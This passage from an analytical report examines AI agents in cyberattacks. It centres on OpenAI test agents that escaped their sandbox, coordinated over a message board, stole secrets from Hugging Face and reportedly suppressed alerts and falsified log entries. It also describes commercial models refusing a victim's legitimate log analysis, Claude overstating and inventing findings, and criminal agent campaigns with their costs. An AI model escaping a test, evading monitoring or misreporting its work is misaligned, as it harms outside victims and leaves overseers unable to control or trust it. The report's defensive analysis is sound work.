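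Hugging Face had a better opportunity to stop the attack before any of this. Almost eleven and a half hours passed between the first leak of secrets and the first command. If the company had noticed the leak and replaced that machine's secrets during the morning, the agents would have had to start again from a much weaker position.

Two of the stolen keys weakened other defences. Hugging Face used one to sign identity tokens, so the agents could issue valid tokens to themselves. Cancelling a stolen token would have achieved little until Hugging Face replaced the signing key. The other key gave access to the company's private network. Hugging Face had put its source code behind that network as an extra layer of defence, but the compromised machines could read the key, so this layer had the same point of failure as the first.

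### Requests that Hugging Face refused

Narrow permissions, or least privilege, did work as intended in places, even after an agent had broken in. One GPT-5.6 agent obtained a server's temporary credentials, which allowed it to read information about that server and the program running there. When it tried to list the rest of the cluster and read the stored secrets, the cluster denied the requests.

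Other agents reached the secrets with different credentials, so the refusal protected Hugging Face only from whoever held that one credential. The damage an attacker can do from a compromised machine depends on the most powerful credential they can reach from it, and the shared connector made the potential damage very large.

Some simpler controls also hindered the agents. METR reports that Hugging Face rejected some of them as bots because their requests came from an OpenAI server. They got around this by going through another company's customer. Several private datasets required the owner's approval, and many of the agents' applications went unanswered. But a few owners said yes, so human approval protects data only if the person asks who is applying and why.

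The agents took control of an application that a customer of Modal, a company that rents out computing, had put online without requiring a login. They did not get from there into Modal's own platform or, by Modal's account, break the isolation between its customers. The damage stopped at the boundary between the customer and Modal because Modal had a working access check, which the customer lacked.

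According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face said that most of the 17,600 recorded actions failed. The failures did not prevent the intrusion, because an agent that makes thousands of attempts needs only a few to succeed. They might have been more useful as a warning. A machine that prepares dataset previews does not need every secret in a cluster, so its first refused request for them would be a good trigger for an alarm.

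Neither Hugging Face's disclosure nor OpenAI's report mentions a rate limit that slowed the agents. An ordinary one might not have helped, because even on Saturday, the busiest day, the recorded actions averaged only about five a minute, spread over many machines and services. The agents obtained the 136 production keys in a single read. A limit on how many new workers or outside machines one account could add to the network would have suited this attack better than a limit on requests, though it would have taken effect only after the first theft of secrets.

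### Alarms over a weekend

In its disclosure of 16 July, Hugging Face said it had found the intrusion by correlating several signals, and credited a system in which language models sort through security alerts. According to noze's summary of the later timeline, several layers of monitoring produced signals during the attack, but nobody connected them or raised their severity as they should have. The two accounts seem to conflict, but they can both be true if the signals were correlated late. The later account is less flattering to the company but more useful to other defenders, because it places the failure after detection.

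The attack also came at a bad time, over a weekend. The agents first obtained secrets from a production machine early on Saturday morning, and the last recorded action was on Monday afternoon. If the first alarm came with that first leak, the response lag was about 58 hours. The agents took roughly 12,700 recorded actions on those three days, far beyond the point at which a more sensitive detector stops helping, according to the earlier response-lag calculation.

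Much of the attack had already stopped by the time Hugging Face's responders ended it on Monday. METR found that a large share of the agents, including all eleven it had identified as the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, at about 01:30 on Sunday. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that some outside process killed them. Without that luck, Hugging Face would have faced many more agents, better organised, for another day and a half.

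Containment worked once it came. METR quotes remaining agents whose keys had stopped working. One told the others that its credential was useless, and another mistook the error for an overloaded server and decided to wait. A cancelled credential stops even a very persistent agent unless it has another, which is why Hugging Face had to replace so many at once.

On 19 July, different agents in a later test attacked OpenAI's research systems. A monitoring tool raised an alarm at 12:03 UTC, and responders began to stop the test runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. They also took over a server and created an administrator account, which responders deleted at 00:55 the next morning.

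These were OpenAI's agents on OpenAI's machines, so the responders could turn them off. A victim has to find and close every route the attacker might use, and most victims seem unlikely to be faster than these responders.

Responding promptly to an alarm also doesn't guarantee a good decision. On 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, the same kind of tool had alerted OpenAI to agents scanning its research network. Staff correctly traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, then advised that there was no need to stop it. Knowing whose agents these were probably made the scan seem less dangerous to them than the same scan from a stranger.

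OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of agents' written reasoning. It says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for. Only the company running a model can read its written reasoning.

### Reconstructing the attack

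Hugging Face published its full timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, on 27 July. The timeline covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, which Hugging Face grouped into about 6,280 clusters of related activity. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, wrote that it also serves as "a crash-course in modern adversarial security approaches".

Of those actions, the 3,779 on 9 July were for leaving OpenAI's test environment and setting up communications, not for attacking Hugging Face. This is why some accounts say the attack lasted four and a half days and others say two and a half.

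Hugging Face had language models read the logs, decode what the agents had sent and list the credentials they had touched, because doing this by hand would have been impractical. It estimates that this took hours instead of days. Decoding mattered because the agents had scrambled much of their traffic. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. A company that relied on that search would have replaced those secrets and left the other three-quarters in use.

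In the passage that Schneier quotes, Hugging Face says it rebuilt the sequence of events from the agents' own logs, which they had left on an outside machine. Other victims can't count on having such logs, because an attacker who expected an investigation might delete them. A company would then have to rely on its own logs, and Hugging Face's had not been enough to stop the attack while it was happening.

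### What the agents did not change

The worst outcome would have been a hidden change to software or models that other people download from Hugging Face. The agents gained write access to the company's source code and opened a draft pull request (a proposed code change) with a harmless-sounding description that did not match its contents. The pull request triggered an automatic test that contacted an outside address, but nobody merged the pull request and no altered software reached production.

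Hugging Face then compared its published packages and container images (bundles of software ready to run) with their expected digests. A digest is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, so even a small alteration changes it. All the digests matched. This is stronger evidence that the software had not been altered than a search of access logs would be, because the agents could issue valid identity tokens, so their actions might have looked legitimate in a log. The comparison requires a record of the expected digests that the attacker could not also alter.

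noze says Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised branches or changes, but OpenAI describes a branch that somebody later deleted. The review may have considered only what remained. This discrepancy does not affect the finding about published software, but it matters for determining whether review stopped the change or the agents abandoned it.

The agents stole data, which integrity checks can't undo. They downloaded four private code repositories and gained access to five datasets of benchmark solutions. They also read an internal database, but noze reports that they never wrote to it and that network records rule out a bulk copy.

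### The defender's lockout

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with leading commercial models. The models refused because the logs were full of real attack commands and their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. noze identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

The safeguards therefore obstructed the victim but not the attacker, whose owner had switched its filters off. METR's researchers had a similar problem inside OpenAI, where the company's cyber filters blocked part of their analysis until it gave them access without those filters.

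Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines instead. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from reaching another company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it. SANS gives the same advice about response tools in general, since many have never processed real attack material.

The advice is harder for smaller companies to follow. A reader commenting on Hugging Face's disclosure asked whether a much smaller model would be good enough for a firm without racks of expensive processors. Another replied that GLM-5.2 would run on four compact AI computers. Neither had measured how well a small model does this work, and a company would want to test one on old logs before an attack. A trusted-access programme, in which an AI company gives vetted defenders a model with fewer restrictions, could also help if the defender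 has joined before an attack.

None of this means that safeguards on commercial models are a mistake. Hugging Face says explicitly that it is not arguing against them.

### What restraint would have changed

After the incident, OpenAI measured how often its models attack outside infrastructure during ExploitGym. It compared the simple instructions it uses for research tests with its production setup, which includes a more detailed prompt and the software that runs the agent. In preliminary experiments, the production setup could reduce the rate of these attacks by a factor of more than 100.

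If each of the 700 agents had independently been 100 times less likely to join, about seven would still have attacked. Seven could do real harm, since according to METR a single agent found the working user credentials and, the next morning, also discovered how to extract secrets from a Hugging Face machine. But the damage would probably have been far smaller, because seven agents could not have tried nearly as many routes at once, and the message board might never have attracted enough of them to matter.

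The figure may reflect a favourable case, since OpenAI says that the tendency "can drop" by this much. OpenAI does not give the two underlying rates, and its report names the production software as ChatGPT in one part and as Codex, its programming agent, in another. OpenAI separately tested a second model that reviews an agent's risky actions before they happen. In each run OpenAI checked, this model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

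Even if the true factor is 20, restraint made a large difference, and it would be wrong to treat all agents as equally dangerous. But Hugging Face could not add OpenAI's prompt to OpenAI's agents or put a reviewer between them and their tools. It did not know the agents were OpenAI's until a week after the attack.

### Other agents that left their tests

Besides Hugging Face and Modal's customer, the agents that week also affected the owner of an account on a storage service that OpenAI calls Organization 1. The owner had exposed the account's credential on the internet, and the agents used the account to store stolen data and tools. OpenAI found no evidence that they reached anything else at that service. Modal's customer and the account's owner had both made a common mistake, and the agents exploited it only because they needed a place to work.

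The Decoder reports, citing METR, that Anthropic's agents have also escaped from sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. METR says improvised message boards have also appeared in incidents with other companies' agents. These cases are a reason not to blame the whole problem on one unusual research model, even though that model accounted for about 95% of the agents in this attack.

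OpenAI's own count is higher. The company told California's attorney general that it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). These agents did not necessarily break into anything. California also alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026. If so, a test run had already reached an outside organisation's private data before the Hugging Face intrusion.

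We can't tell much from the count about how often such failures happen, because nobody has published the number of test runs. METR says that the July experiments alone involved tens of thousands of agents. If OpenAI ran a million agents, 80 failures would be a rate of 0.008%. That rate would sound reassuring to the company, but outside services are affected by the total number of failures, however small the rate.

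Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports, citing the state's complaint, that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Defenders should therefore keep any log they depend on where the accounts it records cannot change it.

### How far to trust the accounts

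Nearly everything known about which controls failed comes from Hugging Face and OpenAI. Both have reputations to protect, so their admissions are more convincing than their reassurances. Hugging Face had no reason to invent an over-privileged connector, and OpenAI had no reason to invent the decision to let a suspicious test continue. Reassurances such as "no customer models were affected" deserve more scrutiny, though the matching digests support that one.

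Both companies also found evidence that the agents were OpenAI's. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. Hugging Face's investigators had independently found the name of an OpenAI server. Both findings would be hard to explain if the agents had not been OpenAI's.

The accounts agree less on the extent of the damage. According to summaries of Hugging Face's timeline, the agents controlled eleven servers, while OpenAI confirms "at least one". OpenAI describes administrator access to one connected cluster and a foothold in another, while noze describes administrator access to several. Each company could see only part of the activity, so these differences don't imply that either is hiding something. Defenders can rely on the sequence of failures more than on the exact totals.

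METR's report is the most independent of the three, but it mainly covers other questions. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover the effectiveness of the safeguards or the extent of the compromise. OpenAI could remove non-public information, and METR says it removed nothing else important to the conclusions unless the report notes the removal. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000.

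There was also far too much material for three people to read, so METR's researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. The same model had taken part in the attack. The researchers caught it making errors and adopting the attackers' point of view, and they could not rule out that it was deliberately deceiving them. At least 7% of the transcripts also contained entries that the agents had falsified, although the ones the researchers found were obvious small tests. METR's broad findings about cooperation and motive rest on many transcripts and messages, so such errors should affect them less than any single anecdote.

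noze points out that nobody has published an independent forensic examination of Hugging Face's systems. A court case might eventually produce something close to one. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's unfair competition law and asked the court to declare its conduct a public nuisance. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports his allegation that the company ignored or missed signs of earlier escapes. OpenAI's own report concedes that some early signals could have led to a quicker response.

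OpenAI answered that every major AI laboratory faces the same challenge and that California was singling it out. It also pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July.

The state wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents once, that would come to $200,000 per defendant, too little to deter a large company. The other demands could cost much more. Bonta wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he calls unlawful, and he wants a court order that would change how it tests its models. No court has ruled on the claims. If the case goes ahead, lawyers for the state could demand internal records and question OpenAI's staff under oath, which neither Hugging Face nor METR had the power to do.

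## Field reports: campaigns in which agents did the work

Criminals and spies have used agents to attack victims they chose. Their campaigns are a better guide to what an ordinary company faces than the attack on Hugging Face, which nobody told OpenAI's agents to carry out. Between the autumn of 2025 and the end of 2026, people did less and less of the work in these campaigns.

### People as approvers

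In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state was using its programming agent, Claude Code, for espionage. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002 and reports roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

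The AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, by Anthropic's estimate. The operators picked the targets and gave the model a false purpose for the work. After that, they mainly gave approval to move from reconnaissance to attack, use stolen credentials, and take particular data. In one example, the agent spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and its operator spent 2 to 10 minutes. Extracting a database took the agent 2 to 6 hours and the operator 5 to 20 minutes. At those rates, one person could supervise about 20 intrusions at once.

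The examples imply that the agent accounted for about 95% of working time, so the 80–90% figure must measure something else or include work that the examples omit. Anthropic inferred that figure from the volume and tempo of requests. The Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* notes that some researchers doubt the campaign was as autonomous or successful as Anthropic reported. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI-enabled Intrusions* (2025) points out that the company did not reveal how it detected the operation or traced it to China, so outsiders can't easily check its account.

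Anthropic's account of its own model's mistakes is easier to believe. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It claimed to have credentials that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results, which used up some of the time they had saved.

The victims had familiar weaknesses. In Anthropic's example, a flaw in an internet-facing system gave the agent access to internal services. The agent also collected credentials from configuration files across the victims' networks and tried them on databases, internal interfaces and logging systems. As at Hugging Face, credentials stored on one machine gave access to many others. The tools were mostly standard open-source ones. Anthropic later gave the campaign its maximum risk score of 100, although the attackers had used about as many techniques as a medium-risk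 group. Their software, which let an agent chain the techniques together, set them apart.

The AI provider's monitoring was the control that worked. Anthropic banned the accounts as it identified them over the next ten days and notified victims. Its report mentions no victim that had detected the intrusion itself. A provider can see the attacks on all 30 organisations together, but only while the attacker uses that provider's model.

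### What stopped the FortiGate attacker

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a much less skilled attacker got into more than 600 FortiGate devices, which are firewalls at the edge of company networks. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud business AWS, attributes the campaign to a Russian-speaking individual or small group that wanted money. The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to plan attacks and write tools, but a person still ran the operation.

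The devices' owners had left the administration page open to the internet, protected by a weak or reused password with no second login factor, so the attacker did not need a flaw in the devices. Each device's configuration file contained more passwords that could be recovered, some of which gave access to the internal network. In several organisations, the attacker copied the complete database of login credentials and then targeted the backup servers, which is often preparation for ransomware.

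The attacker mostly failed at anything beyond these easy routes. Their own notes record patched services, closed ports and flaws that did not exist in the victim's version of the software. They concluded that one victim's main servers were "well-protected". According to AWS, the attacker moved on from hardened networks to less protected ones.

The attacker gave up on hardened targets, partly for reasons that may not last. They could not repair a failed exploit or improvise when the AI's plan didn't fit, and they had hundreds of other open firewalls to try. A stronger agent would have had less trouble repairing exploits and adapting the plan, and the supply of easy targets shrinks as owners fix them.

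AWS warns that lists of known attack tools are of limited use for monitoring, because professional testers use the same tools. It recommends looking for unusual behaviour instead, such as a remote login from an unexpected country or an unexplained request to copy the password database.

### One instruction and no supervision

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reported the first zero-day exploit that Google believes criminals developed with AI. It bypassed the second login factor in a popular administration tool, though attackers still needed a valid password. The tool's developer had written an exception into the login check, which left it incomplete in much the same way as the gym's. The attackers planned to use the exploit on many victims, but Google and the tool's maker may have stopped them in time. The evidence that they used AI is indirect. The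 code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score.

How much of the work people did themselves varied widely that summer. In a case that Claims Journal (2026) describes from Reuters' reporting, a criminal typed terse commands to Cursor, a programming assistant, and received cheerful technical advice full of emojis. Another operator gave Claude and Codex vague prompts and left most of the thinking to them. He got into 14 companies, according to TechRadar's *A newbie hacker used vague low skill prompts in Claude and Codex*. The researchers who studied his logs found plenty of evidence of his identity and location, but no sign that he had sold the access or extorted anyone, which fits Herley's point that gaining access doesn't by itself make money.

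On 30 July the security company Palo Alto Networks described an operator who sent an agent a single instruction over Telegram and left it to do the rest, including choosing targets. According to the Regional Security Operations Center, the agent dropped one product because too few installations looked exploitable, then compared ten product families to find one that was both widely used and seriously flawed. CybersecAsia's *Autonomous AI agent scans 460 targets, exposes hacking infrastructure after error* (2026) reports that the agent scanned more than 460 targets and breached at least three organisations.

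Google's analysts nevertheless wrote in September that they had not yet seen criminals use a "fully autonomous" pipeline against real targets, Help Net Security reports. They may have defined autonomy more strictly, or not seen the Palo Alto Networks case themselves. The same Google report describes an attacker who took over an organisation's cloud account and used it to steal thousands of other organisations' credentials in under six hours. A person supplied the goal and written instructions, and the agents did the scanning, fixed their own errors and changed network addresses. Because the traffic came from a legitimate company's addresses, defences that rely on address reputation would have been unlikely to block it.

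### About four dollars a website

The best public figures on cost come from a campaign against online shops. In October 2026 Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, found about two dozen unprotected control panels for the open-source agent system CAIRN. NorForge linked 14 of them to one Chinese-speaking hacker, according to The Ritz Herald's *One Hacker, $5,000, More Than 100 Breaches*. His campaign had begun on 25 September. He wrote instructions of fewer than 100 Chinese characters, according to a Reuters report carried by The Business Times as *AI agents targeted 1,200 websites and compromised more than 100*, and the agents did almost everything else.

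Within about three weeks they had attacked more than 1,200 sites and broken into those of more than 100 companies. Fagerland estimated that the campaign used about $5,000 worth of tokens, which gives

$$\frac{\$5{,}000}{1{,}200} \approx \$4.17 \text{ per site attacked}, \qquad \frac{\$5{,}000}{100} = \$50 \text{ per company breached}$$

If his estimate is right, both results are upper limits, because the true numbers of sites and companies were higher. By its own count, NorForge attributed 1,139 attack projects to this hacker or group, according to *Hackers Use AI Agents To Make Over 1,200 Break-In Attempts*. That works out to about $4.39 per project, which is similar to those results.

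TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* stresses that the $5,000 is an estimate, not an actual bill. Báo Gia Lai's *Tin tặc dùng AI xâm nhập website*, a Vietnamese newspaper report, says that NorForge had no actual usage data and that the figure leaves out the other costs of running the operation.

A successful break-in took about 23 hours. Hiring a professional tester for that long would cost $1,380 at the $60 an hour paid in the university experiment. Even if the agents' real cost were ten times Fagerland's estimate, the tester would still cost about 33 times as much per site. If failed attempts took as long as successful ones, the hacker had about 55 attacks running at any time.

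Each attempt cost $4.17, so few defenses protect a shop merely by making it too much trouble to attack. If a breached shop is worth $1,000 to the attacker, the shops would have to block 99.6% of attempts to make attacks unprofitable under the condition given earlier, but they blocked about 92%.

Some attackers may not pay for their tokens, because criminals break into companies' cloud accounts and run AI models at the companies' expense. Google's incident responders saw fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a single day and, in the worst cases, $1 million before anyone stopped the abuse, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). Amazon's decoy servers recorded a campaign in which attackers used stolen keys to pay for agents that searched for more keys, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026).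 A hard spending cap on each AI account would limit both the loss and the thief's use of the models, however many addresses the thief uses.

The number of breaches is also somewhat doubtful, because it appears to rest largely on what the agents recorded in their panels, and Anthropic found that such agents claim successes they haven't had. Amazon had the same difficulty with the agents it recorded and could not verify their claims about what they had done elsewhere, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026). But some of the CAIRN breaches were certainly real. The appliance maker SharkNinja and two smaller businesses each confirmed one, and the farm equipment maker Deere said it had taken "necessary remediation actions".

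### Why the shops' defences failed

The agents exploited well-known types of flaws, such as forms that accept unsafe input or pages that let strangers upload programs. The Ritz Herald, which relies on a single commentator, reports that most of these have been documented for over a decade. Careful input checks and up-to-date software would have prevented many of them. The sites were often peripheral, such as support pages or shops run by an outside supplier.

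Hardening the main system did not always protect its owner. At one large company, the agents found no weakness in the public application. The FortiGate attacker left well-defended victims alone, but these agents kept looking for another way into the same company. They searched digital records for its other systems, found a control panel that was open to the internet, and got in after hours of trial and error.

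Monitoring evidently failed at the breached shops, and the attack's speed was not the main reason. Twenty-three hours of probing gave a person enough time to respond, if anyone was watching. None of the companies that answered Reuters said it had caught the intruder itself, and NorForge began notifying the victims. A regional shop or a product support page may well have nobody assigned to read its alarms.

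Separation did limit the damage in at least one case. SharkNinja said that the hacked site was standalone and held only product support information. If that is right, the company achieved containment, the third of the four grades, without having to react quickly, because the site gave access to nothing valuable.

### ARTEX and the three-hour intrusion

On 13 November 2026 the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX, a similar open-source system that criminals and spies had used since at least August. ARTEX needs an outside AI model. In the attackers' installations that the FBI examined, DeepSeek's Flash models were the most common, partly because those models had no "observable guardrails" when the user described the work as a security test. The developer withdrew ARTEX in October after reports of abuse, but copies and a paid edition still circulate, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights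 Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026).

Some intrusions went from target selection to privileged access in under three hours, though IBTimes Australia's *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks* (2026) notes that this was the fastest case, not the average. The agents' activity is conspicuous enough to set off alarms, but a company that needs four hours to respond would have been too late to keep the fastest agents from gaining privileged access.

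In South Korea, attackers using ARTEX took personal data on about 67,000 people from financial institutions that lacked multifactor login. Without a second login factor, stolen or guessed passwords were much more useful, though requiring one would not have stopped every route of attack.

It would have done less for the customers of ConnectWise, a software supplier where attackers took over application identities, the accounts that programs use to reach customers' systems. A program can't confirm a login on a phone, so anyone who has its key can do whatever its permissions allow. The attackers tried to sign in to more than 2,250 customers' Microsoft 365 environments. IBTimes UK explains that this number refers to attempts, though some reports on the alert treat all of these environments as breached. The security company Huntress identified at least 162 compromised environments, according to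 iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026).

The table sets this campaign beside others for which someone has counted both attempts and breaches. Vapor Panda is a Chinese espionage group.

| Campaign | Targets | Known breaches | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with one Telegram instruction | Over 460 | At least 3 | About 0.7% |
| CAIRN against online shops | Over 1,200 | Over 100 | About 8% |
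| ARTEX against ConnectWise customers | Over 2,250 | At least 162 | About 7% |
| ARTEX used by Vapor Panda | Over 200 | At least 9 | About 4.5% |

The shares are only roughly comparable, because a target in the first row may have received one quick scan, whereas the CAIRN agents could work on a shop for a day or more. Investigators may also have missed breaches. The counts for Vapor Panda conflict, since The Vanguard USA reports about 140 breached targets in 11 days. That figure may include targets that were attacked but not breached, but if it is correct, the share in the table is far too low.

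With that exception, more than nine in ten targets seem to have withstood the attacks. That is reassuring for an individual company, but a 7% success rate against 2,250 customers still means 162 victims.

South Korean police arrested seven suspects over attacks, mostly carried out with ARTEX, on more than 90 organisations, according to iAfrica. The threat of arrest can therefore still deter operators, though these arrests came after the theft of about 8.2 million records.

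### From a patch to an attack without a person

Three days after the FBI's alert, Google reported that its analysts had found a system called exploit_agent on an exposed server. Google had not seen such a system in September. It compares the code of popular web applications before and after a security update, works out which flaw the update repaired, then writes an exploit and runs it. NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* (2026) explains that repaired flaws suit language models because the old code, the new code and the release notes narrow the search considerably.

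Patching fails here because owners take too long to install the patch. IT-Administrator's *Google warnt* (2026) describes a separate case, probably also AI-supported, in which attackers targeted hundreds of organisations four days after two flaws in print-server software were disclosed.

Google found that the discovery and exploitation of flaws had been automated, a narrower finding than some headlines suggested. Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks* notes that Google distinguished this from an intrusion that is autonomous at every stage. A person had set up the server and supplied the keys for the AI models, and a comment in the configuration called the project a pilot. The server also held data stolen from victims, but it is unclear how many of the automated attacks had worked.

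Many AI-written exploits don't work. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) reports that hundreds of supposed exploits went online after updates for two flaws in the programming language PHP appeared on 21 October. The exploits were useless, but security researchers still had to check each one, so the models' errors wasted defenders' time as well as attackers'.

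### The attackers who get caught

Most of these campaigns came to light because the attacker was careless. The FortiGate attacker kept plans and stolen data on an open server. The CAIRN panels had no password, and exploit_agent was on an exposed machine. The agent that chose its own targets accidentally published its working directory. In the case of the 14 companies, the owner of a server the hacker was using found the logs and passed them on.

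An attacker who protected the control panel and ran an open model on private hardware would have avoided nearly all of this. The published cases therefore overrepresent careless operators and probably noisy agents. Google's statement that current tools give up stealth for speed is based only on the tools it has been able to see. Irregular's tests also suggested that agents are worse at hiding than at breaking in, but nobody knows how many quiet campaigns are missing from the record.

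Successful defences are missing too. A company whose login page blocks an agent has no incident to investigate and may never learn that the visitor was an agent, so it is much easier to list the controls that failed than the ones that worked. The FortiGate campaign is valuable partly because the attacker recorded their own failed attempts.

Many of the reports also come from companies with something to sell. Google promoted its AI defence products alongside the November report, and AWS follows its findings with a list of its own services. NorForge and ZeroFox are security companies. Anthropic's interests are less obvious, since a report of misuse embarrasses the company but also advertises its model's capabilities. Admissions that run against a company's interests deserve more weight. These include Anthropic's account of invented results and AWS's finding that the attack depended on open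 administration pages and weak passwords, which owners can fix without buying much. The FBI sells nothing, but its alert draws partly on companies' figures.

### Whether the basics are enough

Security specialists read these campaigns in two ways. One is that familiar defences still matter most. AWS concludes that "strong defensive fundamentals" remain the best protection. ZeroFox's *AI Ransomware Toolkit Automates Operations* (2026) says an AI toolkit linked to ransomware "does not change defensive priorities", which it lists as prompt patching, better logins and protective software on each machine. The FBI's advice on ARTEX, summarised in NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* (2026), would also have been sensible ten years ago. The FBI advises owners to list every application that faces the internet, restrict administration pages to trusted networks, limit what programs may do, cap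 requests to business interfaces and search for exposed secrets.

John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat group, accepts most of this. In Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, he says that attackers still go after known, unfixed problems, but much faster and in greater numbers. He concludes that defenders can't keep up by hand and need AI agents of their own. A speaker quoted by CyberScoop in September called for a "patch-all-of-the-time" approach instead of monthly or quarterly patching. PYMNTS's *Hackers Use AI Agents to Do Hacking for Them* (2026) reports that Bank of America had put 3,000 employees and 1,000 contractors to work repairing flaws that AI models had found.

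The two sides disagree less about which controls matter than about whether people can apply them quickly and completely enough. Speed hardly matters for some controls, such as making an administration page unreachable from the internet. The owner has to set these controls up correctly and check that they stay that way, but they work without anyone having to react to the agent.

Securing every site is harder. Suppose a company has 300 websites and keeps 99% of them secure. That would be an excellent record for a team working by hand, but it leaves three sites open to attack, and the company doesn't know which three. At $4.17 each, an attacker could have agents try all 300 for about $1,250. Before agents, few attackers would have worked through the whole list, so missing the last 1% mattered much less.

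The basics are therefore the right controls, and the campaigns give little reason to replace them with something more exotic. The campaigns do support Hultquist's doubts about manual work, but they don't show that every company needs AI defenders. Keeping an automatic inventory, enforcing login rules and shutting down unused sites don't require a language model. Patching is the hardest basic to automate, because a faulty update can stop a business as thoroughly as an intruder can, and many owners want a person to test it first.

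## Industry-wide measurements: the race between exploitation and repair

Patching is hard to automate, but several security companies track it, publishing yearly figures on how soon attackers exploit a flaw and how long owners take to repair it. Most of the latest figures cover 2025, before the larger agent campaigns, so they are more useful as a baseline than as a measure of what agents have changed.

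### Four clocks

Once a flaw becomes public, attackers need time to exploit it and owners need time to install the repair. Once an attacker is inside, it matters how soon they reach a second machine (lateral movement) and how soon someone notices. *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers exploitation and detection in attacks that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated during 2025. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) times lateral movement in criminal intrusions. Verizon's yearly breach report, as CyberScoop summarises it, measures repair at more than 13,000 organisations.

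| Clock | Latest figure | Year before | Cases covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of a patch to exploitation | Mean of −7 days | −1 day | Exploited flaws that Google tracks |
| Detection of a known exploited flaw to full repair | Median of 43 days | 32 days | Verizon's 13,000 organisations |
| Entry to lateral movement | Average of 29 minutes | About 48 minutes | Criminal intrusions that CrowdStrike observed |
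| Entry to detection | Median of 14 days | 11 days | Intrusions that Mandiant investigated |

All four moved in the attackers' favour. The 48 minutes is implied by CrowdStrike's statement that attackers were 65% faster than in 2024.

None of these samples is random. Like the published reports on agent campaigns, Mandiant's figures leave out attacks that a company's controls turned away.

### What minus seven days means

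Google's analysts put the mean time to exploit, counted from the release of the patch, at 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Zero-days, which attackers exploit before a patch exists, have negative times, and enough of them can pull the mean below zero. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, takes the figure to mean that attackers "routinely" exploit flaws before a patch is available.

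That does not make patching pointless. Suppose attackers exploit nine flaws ten days after the patch and a tenth flaw 160 days before it. The mean is

$$\frac{9 \times 10 - 160}{10} = -7 \text{ days}$$

but an owner who installs every patch within a week is protected against nine of the ten.

VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, measures how often attackers exploit a flaw on or before the day it is published in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue. Its *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) found evidence of such early exploitation for 28.96% of the flaws newly exploited in 2025, up from 23.6% in 2024. The share fell to 23.43% in the first half of 2026, according to *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026). For about three-quarters of exploited flaws, the first evidence of an attack came after publication, when owners who acted quickly could often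 have been ready.

Garrity also found that the median time from publication to evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* gives a median of five days, down from 8.5, for flaws to reach the US government's list of exploited flaws. These figures can all be right because a few very early attacks affect a mean far more than a median, and the samples differ. VulnCheck's count includes old flaws that attackers start exploiting years later, while Rapid7 seems to concentrate on serious new ones. A time to exploit quoted without its starting point and sample can therefore mislead in either direction.

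The same figures show that the number of published flaws grew faster than the number exploited. In the first half of 2026, new CVE records rose 45% from the previous six months, but newly exploited flaws rose only 10%. About 200 flaws were attacked within a month of publication, much as in 2024 and 2025. AI-assisted searching explains only part of the increase in records. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) also cites cleared backlogs and closer scrutiny of projects that few people had examined before.

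### Repair takes longer than it did

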